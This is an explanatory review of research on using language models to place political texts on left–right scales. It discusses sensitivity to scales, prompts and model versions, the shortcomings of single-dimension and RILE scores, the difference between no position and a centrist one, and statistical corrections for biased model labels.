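More reasoning before the answer helped only a little. Moving the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting reduced the average change in z by 0.006 to 0.016, depending on the feature. But for Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category when the scale's range changed rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent.

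Changing the scale affected all five models to a similar degree. The choice of model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in sensitivity to the scale, though the models could still give different scores from one another.

### The comparison of 17 methods

Parschan's comparison looks more reassuring. He varied the settings of each method, such as the model, the prompt or the number of topics, and attempted 5,537 runs in all on German and American manifestos, speeches and tweets. For 13 of the 17 methods, the choice of settings explained less than a tenth of the variation that remained after he allowed for differences between parties, countries and types of text.

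His measure depends on a specific model of the scores:

score = effect of the party and context + shift for the settings + remainder

The shift is the same for every party. If τ² is the variance of the shifts and σ² is the variance of the remainders, then sensitivity is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a method places three parties at 2, 5 and 8. The table shows two ways in which new settings could change these positions.

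| Settings | Party A | Party B | Party C | ρ when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 8 | – |
| Every party one point further right | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Order reversed | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The first change moves every party by the same amount, so ρ is 1 even though the order of the parties and the distances between them stay the same. The second reverses the whole party system, but the average stays at 5, so there is no common shift and ρ is 0. Parschan points out this limitation. A low ρ shows that changing the settings doesn't push all the parties in the same direction, but the parties may still have changed places. ρ also doesn't show how many points the scores moved, because it is a share of the variation.

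Latent Semantic Scaling, one of the older methods, provides a real example. It starts from lists of words that the researcher associates with the left and the right. It placed the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) on the far right of the German manifestos when the starting list was the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when a different list was used. Yet ρ for this method was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.10 when Parschan corrected the direction of the reversed scales.

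For methods that use language models, he also reports how often a run reversed the order of the two parties that should be furthest apart, such as the German Greens and the AfD.

| Method | ρ | Combinations of settings | Runs with the two parties reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and averaging | 0.09 | 24 | 6.8% |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.08 | 14 | 0% |
| Summarising, then scoring | 0.02 | 6 | 0% |
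| Concept-guided comparison | 0.81 | 4 | 12.5% |

The last column is better evidence of a stable order than ρ is, although it covers only one pair of parties per country. Asking directly about left and right mostly avoids the reversals common in methods based on word counts.

The high figure for concept-guided comparison comes from only eight successful runs, and it drops to 0.36 once the reversed scales are flipped. For this method and for summarising and scoring, Parschan changed only the language model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether changing the prompt would have mattered more.

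### Changing the model or its version

Benoit and colleagues ran their manifesto study in August and September 2024 and again in December, with newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o but the same version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The re-run therefore tested repetition and a change of version together. They also repeated the study with three open models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how well the pooled scores correlated.

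| Issue | First run and re-run | Commercial and open models |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Social and lifestyle issues | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Immigration | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| European integration | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Switching models changed the ranking of the parties only slightly more than rerunning the study did. On decentralisation, where most manifestos take similar positions, the rerun had a lower correlation than the switch in models.

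Individual scores show the same pattern. On taxes and public services, alpha was 0.90 both when one model scored the same manifesto twice and when two different models scored it. On the environment, alpha was 0.79 for one model scoring twice and 0.74 for two different models.

This is good evidence that minor updates do little harm to a ranking based on many pooled scores. It is weaker evidence about larger changes, because the newer versions came out only a few months after the ones they replaced. A larger change, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, greatly improved the scores for congressional tweets. Correlations also can't show whether a new version places every party further left.

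If a company changes or withdraws a model, other researchers can't repeat the study, and researchers running a year-long project may mistake a change in the model for a change in politics. Abraham and colleagues suggest keeping a "frozen" copy of the model and using it for every task. This is possible with open models, and Benoit and colleagues saved the files of the three open models they used. For commercial models, they recorded the exact version. They also avoided the chat websites, where a model may search the web while answering.

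### Order, average and category

The stable and unstable results are compatible because the studies measured different things. For example, a large set of texts might have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 on one scale. A second scale might then move every score by 0.07, either all to the right or each in a random direction.

| Direction of the change | Correlation between the two sets of scores | Change in the average | Texts that change category |
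|---|---|---|---|
| All to the right | 1.00 | 0.07 | 14% |
| Left or right at random | 0.97 | 0 | 14% |

In both cases, the correlations are as high as those in Benoit and colleagues' re-run, yet about as many texts change category as in Jo and colleagues' test of political leaning. A particular text may therefore change category even when the correlation is 0.97.

Whether scores shift in the same direction matters when researchers average them. Random changes would typically move the average of 100 texts by only 0.007, but a common shift would move it by the full amount. A common shift doesn't change the parties' ranking if every party's texts go through the same procedure, but it would create a false difference between parties if two studies had scored them on different scales. Parschan's measure would detect the common shift but not the random changes.

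Jo and colleagues' two measures ignore direction, so they can't distinguish between these cases. But another of their results suggests that the changes don't fully cancel out. The share of news sentences that the models placed in the centre ranged from 44 to 67 per cent across the scales. A researcher counting the politically neutral sentences among the 1,700 could therefore have got about 750 or about 1,140, depending on the scale chosen.

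## What does a single left–right scale leave out?

A score in the middle of a left–right scale can mean several things. Suppose a model rates four texts from 0 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative), once on economic policy and once on social questions, and a researcher averages each text's two ratings.

| Text | Economic policy | Social questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's manifesto | 2 | 8 | 5 |
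| Party B's manifesto | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Party C's manifesto | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A soup recipe | No position | No position | 5, if the model has to give a number |

Party A wants high public spending, little immigration and strict abortion laws. Party B wants low taxes and liberal social laws. They are six points apart on both the economic and the social scale, but averaging the two scales gives them the same score as Party C, which is moderate on everything.

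Asking directly for a left–right score doesn't avoid the problem, because the model then has to decide how much each subject counts. If w is the weight it puts on economics, then

score = w × economic position + (1 − w) × social position

With a weight of 0.8, Party A scores 3.2 and Party B scores 6.8. With a weight of 0.2, the scores are reversed. Two models could therefore interpret both manifestos correctly and still each place a different party further right.

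### Why researchers use one dimension

A single left–right score summarises a party's positions well when its view on one issue, such as taxes, is a good guide to its views on others, such as crime and the environment. Däubler and Benoit, in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, cite Gabel and Huber's description of left–right as the "super-issue" that most constrains what parties say about everything else. Gara notes that this assumption of linked positions suits two-party legislatures much better than the Middle East and North Africa.

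The terms are also useful because nearly everyone in politics knows them. *The limits of ideological globalization* quotes a description of left–right as a "political Esperanto", a common language for voters and party leaders. A researcher comparing hundreds of parties may reasonably give up some precision for a measure that covers all of them.

How much one score can summarise depends on the correlation r between the scales it replaces. For two scales with the same spread and a positive correlation, the sum of the two captures this share of the total variation:

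share captured = (1 + r) / 2

A single score can capture 95 per cent of the variation in two scales if their correlation is 0.9, but only half if they are uncorrelated. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (Golub and Padó, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.48 between the left–right index and the GAL–TAN cultural scale, both calculated from Manifesto Project data. GAL–TAN runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. At that correlation, a single score would capture about 74 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation probably arises because both scales count statements about traditional morality and law and order.

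### Where positions diverge

In *The struggle over dimensionality*, De Vries and Marks (2012) describe political scientists as uncertain about the value of left and right, which they call "radical simplifications". In Europe, two or three dimensions often describe parties better than one. *Complexity in the European party space* used the Chapel Hill survey to compare several models of party positions in 24 countries, and found that three dimensions fitted best in every country. But the relationships between the dimensions varied considerably, so how well a party's economic position predicts its cultural position may depend on the country.

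Koedam, Binding and Steenbergen (2025), in *Multidimensional Party Polarization in Europe*, use these correlations to calculate how many dimensions a party system effectively has. Two scales that always agree count as one dimension, and two unrelated scales count as two.

European integration is especially hard to place on a single scale. When Däubler and Benoit fitted two dimensions to manifesto data, they found that criticism of the European Union could indicate either economically left-wing or culturally right-wing views. A model given only the sentence "We will take powers back from Brussels" has no evidence of whether the party objects to market rules or to immigration. Calls for decentralisation are also ambiguous, since they may come from economically right-wing or culturally liberal parties.

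Even two dimensions can leave out a country's main dispute. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B (both from 2024), vote on real motions from three national parliaments. They worked out how parties' votes related to their positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, then used that relationship to place the models on an economic and a cultural scale.

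On Spanish motions, the models came closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts. Neither scale measures support for Catalan independence, so this result doesn't mean that the models favour it. On 2,701 Dutch motions, the models' economic positions were similar to those of progressive parties such as GroenLinks–PvdA and D66. But on the cultural scale the models scored about 5 to 6, while those parties scored about 1 to 2. Someone who saw only the economic result would think the models were much closer to these parties than they are.

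Religious and regional divisions cause similar problems elsewhere. For the Middle East and North Africa, Gara uses separate dimensions for the role of religion in the state, the Palestinian question, and the choice between armed resistance and normalising relations with Israel, because none of them can be reduced to left and right.

Voters can be left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others. Someone who wants both more redistribution and less immigration may find no party that agrees with them on both. If a model reads that person's posts and places them in the middle of the scale, they will look like a moderate, even if they hold strong views on everything they write about.

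### The Manifesto Project's left–right index

The Manifesto Project's left–right index, often called RILE, combines economic, social and foreign policy into one score. Its thirteen left-wing categories include welfare expansion, nationalisation, peace and support for international cooperation. Its thirteen right-wing categories include free enterprise, traditional morality, law and order and support for the military.

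Suppose 20 per cent of Party A's statements call for more welfare, 20 per cent call for law and order, and the rest fall outside the index. The first two groups cancel out, so Party A scores 0. Party B also scores 0 if 20 per cent of its statements support free enterprise, 20 per cent support international cooperation, and the rest fall outside the index. A manifesto with no statements in any of the index's 26 categories scores 0 too.

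Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed the log-ratio formula as a better alternative to existing left–right scales, but it still gives the same score to a text with equal numbers of left and right statements and a text with neither. The formula adds 0.5 to each count, so a text with 20 left and 20 right statements scores log(20.5 / 20.5) and a text with none scores log(0.5 / 0.5), both of which equal 0.

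Critics also question the choice of categories. Ian Budge and Thomas Meyer defend it on the grounds that it reflects opposing arguments in the work of thinkers such as Marx and Herbert Spencer. Däubler and Benoit instead let the data show which categories separate parties. They used an extension of Wordfish that counts coded statements instead of words:

log(expected number of statements) = a + y + b × θ

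Here a adjusts for the manifesto's length, y adjusts for how common the category is, and θ is the party's position. The value of b shows how strongly a category is associated with left or right. If b is close to 0, left and right parties use the category about equally, after adjusting for manifesto length.

Most of the index's categories pointed in the expected direction, but statements in favour of political authority and the constitution weren't clearly right-wing, and calls to expand education weren't clearly left-wing. The index also leaves out some categories that separated parties well, such as opposition to multiculturalism on the right and Marxist analysis on the left.

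For 546 manifestos from Western democracies since 1972, the new positions correlated at 0.81 with experts' left–right placements, compared with 0.67 for the RILE index. This counts against RILE, but it is also good evidence for a general left–right dimension. The model had no information about which categories were supposed to be left-wing, yet it produced a dimension that closely matched what experts mean by left and right.

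RILE has some support outside Europe. Tarouco, Madeira and Vieira (2022) report in *Manifestos and ideology* that its positions for Latin American parties are quite similar to some other assessments. In *Two is Better than One?*, Trastulli (2022) is more concerned about Western Europe, where party competition has been moving away from the old contest between a libertarian left and an authoritarian right. A single index is worst at describing parties like A and B, which don't fit the old pattern.

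### Predicting two scales together

Golub and Padó tested whether models could predict RILE and GAL–TAN better together than separately. Because the two scales are correlated, they expected learning one to help with the other. They trained models on 1,005 manifestos from 2000 to 2018, containing more than a million sentences, and tested them on 147 manifestos from 2019 to 2023. All the texts were in English or machine-translated into it.

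They compared three approaches:

- SBERT and ModernBERT, two relatively small language models, labelled each sentence, and a formula turned the labels into a score for the manifesto.
- BigBird and ModernBERT predicted scores for long passages, and Golub and Padó averaged them.
- Olmo 3 7B, a small chatbot-style model, labelled sentences from a prompt without any training on the task.

For joint prediction, the trained models learned both scales at once, and Olmo gave both labels in one answer. The table shows rank correlations with the scores based on human coding.

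| Method | RILE, separately | RILE, jointly | GAL–TAN, separately | GAL–TAN, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, sentences | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| ModernBERT, sentences | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| BigBird, passages | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ModernBERT, passages | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B, sentences | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Joint prediction made little difference to most of the trained models and made Olmo worse. A second joint method, which trained models to group similar sentences together, also lowered the correlations. Golub and Padó suggest that the two scales may be too weakly related for one to help with the other.

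The trained models may also have little room to improve. SBERT's F1 score for labelling sentences as left, right or other was 0.66, the same as the agreement between human coders in an earlier reliability study. That study covered only about 1,700 pieces of English text, so the comparison is rough.

The trained models predicted GAL–TAN nearly as well as RILE, so researchers who have the labelled data to train such a model can add a cultural scale without losing much accuracy.

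The results for Olmo are weaker evidence about language models in general, because it is a small model and Golub and Padó didn't try to improve its prompts. The meaning of the scale also differed between prompts. When Olmo labelled RILE separately, they asked it what "political position" a sentence expressed and gave it the options right-wing, left-wing or neutral, without defining them. The joint prompt described the same options as positions on "economic policy". A promise of tougher policing counts as right-wing in RILE but isn't about economic policy, so this difference may explain some of the drop from 0.67 to 0.61.

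The trained models also placed manifestos too close to the centre. The models that labelled sentences mislabelled more than 30 per cent of the left-wing, right-wing, GAL and TAN ones, largely because "other" was so common in the training data, and such errors pull scores towards 0.

### "Left" changes meaning across countries and decades

The same policy can be left-wing in one country and uncontroversial in another. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of universal healthcare, which Americans tend to see as left-wing but mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support. If a prompt doesn't specify which country's politics to use, a model might score a European conservative's defence of public healthcare as left-wing.

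The issues that divide left from right also vary. Däubler and Benoit applied their method to Belgian and Danish manifestos that coders had sorted into 213 detailed topics, which were not designed to measure ideology. In Belgium, the three most left-wing topics were hazardous waste, energy research and nuclear power. In Denmark, air pollution and renewable energy were among the most left-wing topics, and criminal law and law enforcement were among the most right-wing. A model that associated "left" mainly with nationalisation and trade unions would miss much of what separated these parties.

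The meanings of left and right also change over time. In the 1950s and 1960s, voters with less education and lower incomes tended to support left-wing parties in Western democracies. By the 2000s, highly educated voters had moved to the left, while high-income voters still tended to vote for the right. MZES's *The Left-Right Ideology*, a research project in Mannheim, assumed that competition between parties keeps redefining left and right. It criticised studies that use RILE's fixed categories for every country and period.

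The meaning of "left" and "right" can depend on which issues people are thinking about. In *The changing meaning of left and right*, Giebler, Meyer and Wagner (2021) studied how German voters placed the AfD, whose programme had changed fundamentally. A voter's left–right placement of the party was more closely related to the party's position on an issue when the AfD talked about that issue a lot, and when the voter cared about it. In the earlier formula, this means the weights changed with the campaign and differed between voters.

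A single left–right score makes it difficult to compare parties over time. If a model gives a party a 5 in 1990 and a 7 in 2020, the party may have moved to the right, or the model may have given more weight to immigration because the later manifesto discusses it more. Separate scores for economics and immigration would help distinguish these explanations. But even on a specific issue, equal scores can mean different things. Gara gives the example of alignment with the West, which Israeli parties treat as a matter of national survival and Arab parties argue over on ideological grounds.

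### No position is different from a centrist position

A centrist text states a moderate view or supports a compromise. Other texts may describe both sides without choosing one, discuss politics but not the issue in question, or have nothing to do with politics. Many labelling schemes give several of these the same label. For example, a prompt in *The explanation makes sense* (2026) defines news in the centre as either neutral or balanced between left and right. A weather report could therefore get the same label as an article that compares two parties' tax plans.

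In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave apolitical and centrist texts the same "neutral" label when classifying language models' training data. They acknowledge that centrism is an ideology, but argue that even experts struggle to tell centrist texts from apolitical ones consistently. For example, a factual description of a country's tax system may seem apolitical until someone adds a few words about its inefficiencies.

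The researchers were interested only in left- and right-leaning texts, so they set the neutral ones aside. The table shows what the average scores would be with neutral texts included, scoring left as −1, neutral as 0 and right as 1. The averages are calculated from the study's counts for two datasets used to train Olmo 3: general text from the first stage of training, and example conversations used later.

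| Dataset | Left | Right | Neutral | Average with neutral texts | Average without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 18,196 | 10,260 | 445,381 | −0.017 | −0.28 |
| Example conversations | 3,289 | 523 | 141,115 | −0.019 | −0.73 |

Both datasets look almost perfectly centrist and almost identical when the neutral texts are included, but without those texts both lean left, the example conversations much more strongly.

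One solution is to check whether a text is political before classifying its position. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) did this with a separate classifier on a large collection of news articles labelled left, centre or right. It removed only articles classified as non-political with very high confidence, to avoid losing political ones.

#### Leaving a score blank

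Gara applies a similar rule to parties. On his scales, a 0 means a party is in the middle of a dispute. If the dispute doesn't concern the party, he leaves the cell blank. For instance, he doesn't score Jewish-Israeli parties on pan-Arabism, and he scores positions on sectarian power-sharing only in countries that have such a system.

In Gara's 2026 panel study, only 11 of the 80 parties had scores on sectarian power-sharing. If those 11 averaged 6, filling the other 69 cells with zeros would reduce the average to 66/80, or about 0.8. That average would mostly reflect how many parties the question didn't apply to. Gara excludes any dimension with fewer than 30 scores from region-wide comparisons.

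During a state's collapse, there may be no settled government for a party to support or oppose. Under Gara's current rule, the question still applies, though he thinks such cells should be blank too.

#### What a missing score means

Benoit and colleagues also distinguished a middle position from no position in their manifesto study. On taxes and spending, a 4 on their seven-point scale meant a balanced approach, while NA meant that the text gave no clear position. But an NA could also mean that the model failed to find the relevant passage.

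Human experts' missing answers have the same ambiguity. In an earlier survey of 58 experts on British parties, at least 54 placed the Conservatives on each issue, but only 29 placed Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, on immigration. The other half may have thought the party had no immigration policy, or may not have known what that policy was.

The number of missing scores in the manifesto study depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. The table shows the percentage missing for each model.

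| Issue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Social and lifestyle issues | 24 | 21 | 38 |
| Immigration | 42 | 24 | 27 |
| European integration | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Environment | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Decentralisation | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| All issues | 21 | 9 | 16 |

GPT-4o's figures are the lowest because it often inferred positions that the manifestos didn't state.

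Later models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Attia and Chudziak tested seven models' knowledge of Japanese and South Korean parties' manifestos, and instructed them to indicate when they weren't confident. Claude Sonnet did so in 54.2 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Claude chose the right level of emphasis in about 45 per cent of the cases it answered, compared with 25.5 per cent for Gemini, though Claude may have answered only the easier questions.

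The models also tended not to label an issue as ignored by a party. Across all seven, they rated an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2 per cent of the time, but the manifesto coding supported this in only 33.7 per cent of cases. They were given only the parties' names, so they might do better if given the manifestos too.

Inferring a party's missing positions from its stated ones can make politics look more one-dimensional than it is. Suppose a party's manifesto proposes left-wing economic policies but doesn't mention social questions. A model that relies on the usual pattern would infer that the party is socially liberal and might give it a 2, although its actual position is a conservative 8. If this happens with many parties, economic and social scores will correlate strongly partly because the model inferred one from the other. Leaving the missing scores blank avoids that mistake but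 can still distort the results, since parties may avoid an issue because their position on it is unpopular.

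## How do classification errors distort the studies built on them?

Researchers usually classify texts to compare groups, such as two newspapers or two parties. A classifier that labels most texts correctly can still make the groups look different when they aren't, because errors don't cancel out when they are more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose two news outlets each publish 40 per cent right-leaning articles. A classifier catches 90 per cent of these at both outlets, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other articles at the first outlet and 15 per cent at the second. If p is the true share, s is the share of right-leaning articles that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other articles that it wrongly flags, then

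measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

This gives 0.36 + 0.03, or 39 per cent, for the first outlet and 0.36 + 0.09, or 45 per cent, for the second. The classifier puts the outlets six percentage points apart even though it classifies 90 per cent of all the articles correctly.

Collecting more articles makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 articles from each outlet, chance could easily explain a gap of six points. With 1,000 from each, the gap is statistically significant (p is about 0.007), and with 10,000 hardly anyone would attribute it to chance.

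If the classifier made the same errors at both outlets, the measured gap would be (s − f) times the true one. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.05, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5. Equal error rates therefore shrink real differences without creating false ones, but unequal rates can even reverse a difference. If only 35 per cent of the second outlet's articles leaned right, its measured share would be 41 per cent, and it would still seem further right than the first.

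Error rates could differ in this way if a model reacts to party names, or if one outlet writes more about topics that the model associates with the right.

### Similar accuracy, different findings

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. Three imaginary annotators read the notes of 10,000 patients and recorded who had a reaction. The new drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

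| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of all labels wrong | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 94% | 1.43 |

Labels from the least accurate of the three annotators produced the most accurate estimate of the drug's safety. The other two annotators were equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

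Real models differ in similar ways. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, even models that scored above 60 per cent disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the questions. Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies, replacing the original human labels with labels from eight open models.

The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' scores for the children's social studies essays had shown an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a positive effect, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. Agreement with the human graders didn't predict which model came closest to their result. The scores from gpt-oss-120b had the highest correlation with the graders' (0.73) but produced a fairly small effect, while Gemma's correlation was only 0.65.

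The second study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. This result held with classifications from the two gpt-oss models, but it reversed with those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b classified half of the news items differently.

Crowd workers produced the original labels in the Russian study, so the reversal doesn't prove that Gemma and Qwen were wrong. But a researcher who had used only one model could have published either conclusion, depending on the model. Neither study measured left–right position, but deciding whom a news report credits or blames requires a similar kind of judgment.

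### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on a much larger scale. They collected 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. The labels came from 18 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. One hypothesis might compare right-wing economic statements in Conservative and Labour manifestos, and another might compare tweets that do and don't contain the word "Trump". Baumann and colleagues ran each comparison with human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

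- a false positive, where only the model's labels showed a significant difference
- a missed difference, where only the human labels showed one
- a reversed difference, where both showed one but in opposite directions

Their overall error rate is

overall rate = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The false positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses where they showed one. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight.

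| Source of labels | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o's false positive rate was 26 per cent, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected from a significance test at the usual threshold. Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41 per cent on average.

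A researcher who always reported "no difference" would be wrong 50 per cent of the time, and the smallest Llama model did no better. The share of published findings based on GPT-4o's labels that are wrong depends on which hypotheses researchers test and how large the real differences are, so GPT-4o's overall rate of 31 per cent is not an estimate of that share.

Some of the wrong conclusions may also come from results that fall just on either side of the significance threshold. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed difference, although the results are almost the same. For GPT-4o, the estimated effect differed significantly from the human one in 61 per cent of the wrong conclusions. The other 39 per cent could be ordinary noise. But when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results, the average overall rate of wrong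 conclusions hardly changed.

High agreement among human coders was no guarantee of safety either, since it didn't predict how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

### Results for ideology

The study's summary gives an error rate of over 65 per cent for ideology with some models. In the full results, only Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 1B had rates that high, both at 66 per cent and only on the tweets. The table gives the overall rates for four stronger or more widely used models.

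| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American news articles: left, centre or right | 49% | 57% | 47% | 50% |
| Tweets: one of two political labels | 30% | 49% | 39% | 50% |
| British manifesto sentences: economic left or right | 14% | 10% | 7% | 24% |
| British manifesto sentences: social policy | 30% | 27% | 21% | 21% |

For news articles, none of the four did meaningfully better than always reporting no difference. They were much more reliable on economic policy in manifestos, perhaps because the differences between British parties are large enough to be detected despite many labelling errors. The link between better classification and fewer wrong conclusions was also strongest on that task (r = −0.46). For news articles, the correlation was only −0.06.

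The tweet figures come from fewer tests than the other figures. Baumann and colleagues dropped any combination of model and prompt that gave unusable answers more than 1 per cent of the time. Judging by the published counts, only about 30 of the 90 combinations for tweets remained.

The newest of these models date from early 2025. Larger models made fewer mistakes, so current ones probably do better, but the improvement slowed with size. The overall rate of mistakes fell by 14 points from Llama's 1B model to its 8B model, but by only 5 from 8B to 70B.

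### Does the prompt matter?

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. Prompt design accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation that the regression explained, the task for 21 per cent, and classification performance, measured by F1, for 8 per cent. Another 67 per cent came from whether the analysis found a significant difference and how close the result was to the significance threshold.

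The prompt still matters, because a model's F1 differed by more than 10 points on average between its best and worst prompts. The regression held F1 constant, so it excluded any benefit a prompt had through better classification. It also explained only 15 per cent of the total variation and recorded just two features of each prompt: whether it contained worked examples and how detailed it was. The result shows that adding examples or detail offers little protection beyond any improvement in classification.

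The choice of prompt matters even more when someone is looking for a particular result. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven strongest models, the figure was 70 per cent. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, because seven models with five prompts each give a researcher 35 chances of a false positive.

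One way to stop researchers from choosing a model for its results is to have them publish the analysis plan in advance and run it on a model released later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a test of this with seven setups that had produced a false result on an existing model. Six of the seven no longer produced it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This method can't remove an error that the old and new models share.

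### Correcting the results with human labels

Researchers can remove the bias without knowing why a model makes mistakes, as long as people label a random sample of the texts. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version of this design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces each of the model's labels with

corrected label = M + (R / π) × (H − M)

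M is the model's label and H is the human label. Both are 1 for right-leaning text and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the text for human labelling.

If people label a tenth of the articles, R/π is 10 for those articles and 0 for the rest. If the sample includes an article that the model wrongly flagged, that article's corrected label is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. This is not useful as a label for a single article, but R/π averages 1 over all possible samples, so the two Ms cancel out and the average corrected label equals the average human label. This holds however biased the model is, as long as the researcher knows π and every text has some chance of selection.

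In the example of the two outlets, suppose people label a random 100 of each outlet's 1,000 articles, and the errors in the sample match the overall rates. The corrections are then as follows:

| | First outlet | Second outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Share according to the model | 39% | 45% |
| Right-leaning articles missed, out of 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Other articles wrongly flagged, out of 100 | 3 | 9 |
| Correction | +1 point | −5 points |
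| Corrected share | 40% | 40% |

The full method replaces M with a prediction from a second model, which is trained on the human-labelled texts and can use other information about each text, such as its source. Egami and colleagues train this model on one part of the sample and use it to correct another part, so it never corrects a text it was trained on.

In a simulation with a 90 per cent accurate classifier, 95 per cent confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. In a test on 10,000 congressional bills, half of them about the economy, using the correction method to combine human labels with GPT-3's reduced the typical error by 14 per cent compared with using the human labels alone, and by 31 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

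### Choosing which texts people should label

With a random sample, human coders spend much of their time on texts that the model has already labelled correctly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, developed confidence-driven inference to avoid this. The model gives each label a confidence score, and a second program uses the human labels collected so far to learn how confidence relates to error. Texts with a higher predicted error are then more likely to go to a person. Dividing by π, each text's probability of being sent to a person, stops these difficult texts from counting too much.

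The method also limits how far the results depend on the model:

corrected share = average of [λ × M + (R / π) × (H − λ × M)]

Setting λ to 1 gives the same correction as before, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The method picks the λ that should give the smallest error. In the two-outlet example, a model that mislabelled 30 per cent of the articles would add more noise at λ = 1 than it removed, so a lower λ would be better.

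Gligorić and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 2,000 American news articles. They aimed for intervals that would contain the true share of left- or right-leaning articles 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the intervals did so over 100 trials, and how many human labels would have given the same precision as the 500 they used.

| Share estimated | GPT-4o alone | With the correction | Equivalent human labels |
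|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2% | 97% | 650 |
| Right-leaning | 90% | 91% | 820 |

GPT-4o's uncorrected labels were fine for one side of politics and almost useless for the other, and a researcher without human labels couldn't have known which side's labels were fine. In another task, on headlines about global warming, GPT-4o's labels reversed the relationship between a headline's wording and its stance, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on that task than on the study's other two.

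### Fewer false positives, more missed differences

Correcting for a model's classification errors makes an estimate less biased but also less certain. An uncorrected analysis of 2,000 model labels assumes they are all correct. If the correction uses 200 human labels to measure the model's errors, a different sample of 200 would give a somewhat different result. The confidence interval has to be wider to allow for this, so more real differences fall short of statistical significance.

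The table shows the consequences for the two outlets, with 1,000 articles each and the same error rates as before. The figures are approximate.

| Labels used | Chance of reporting a difference when there is none | Chance of detecting a real 6-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 78% | Very high or very low, depending on which outlet is further right |
| 200 human labels alone | 5% | 14% |
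| Model's labels, corrected with the 200 human labels | 5% | 24% |
| Human labels for all 2,000 articles | 5% | 78% |

The correction prevents most of the false positives and does better than the human sample alone, but it still misses a real six-point difference about three times out of four. Only more human labels or a more accurate model would make such misses much less frequent.

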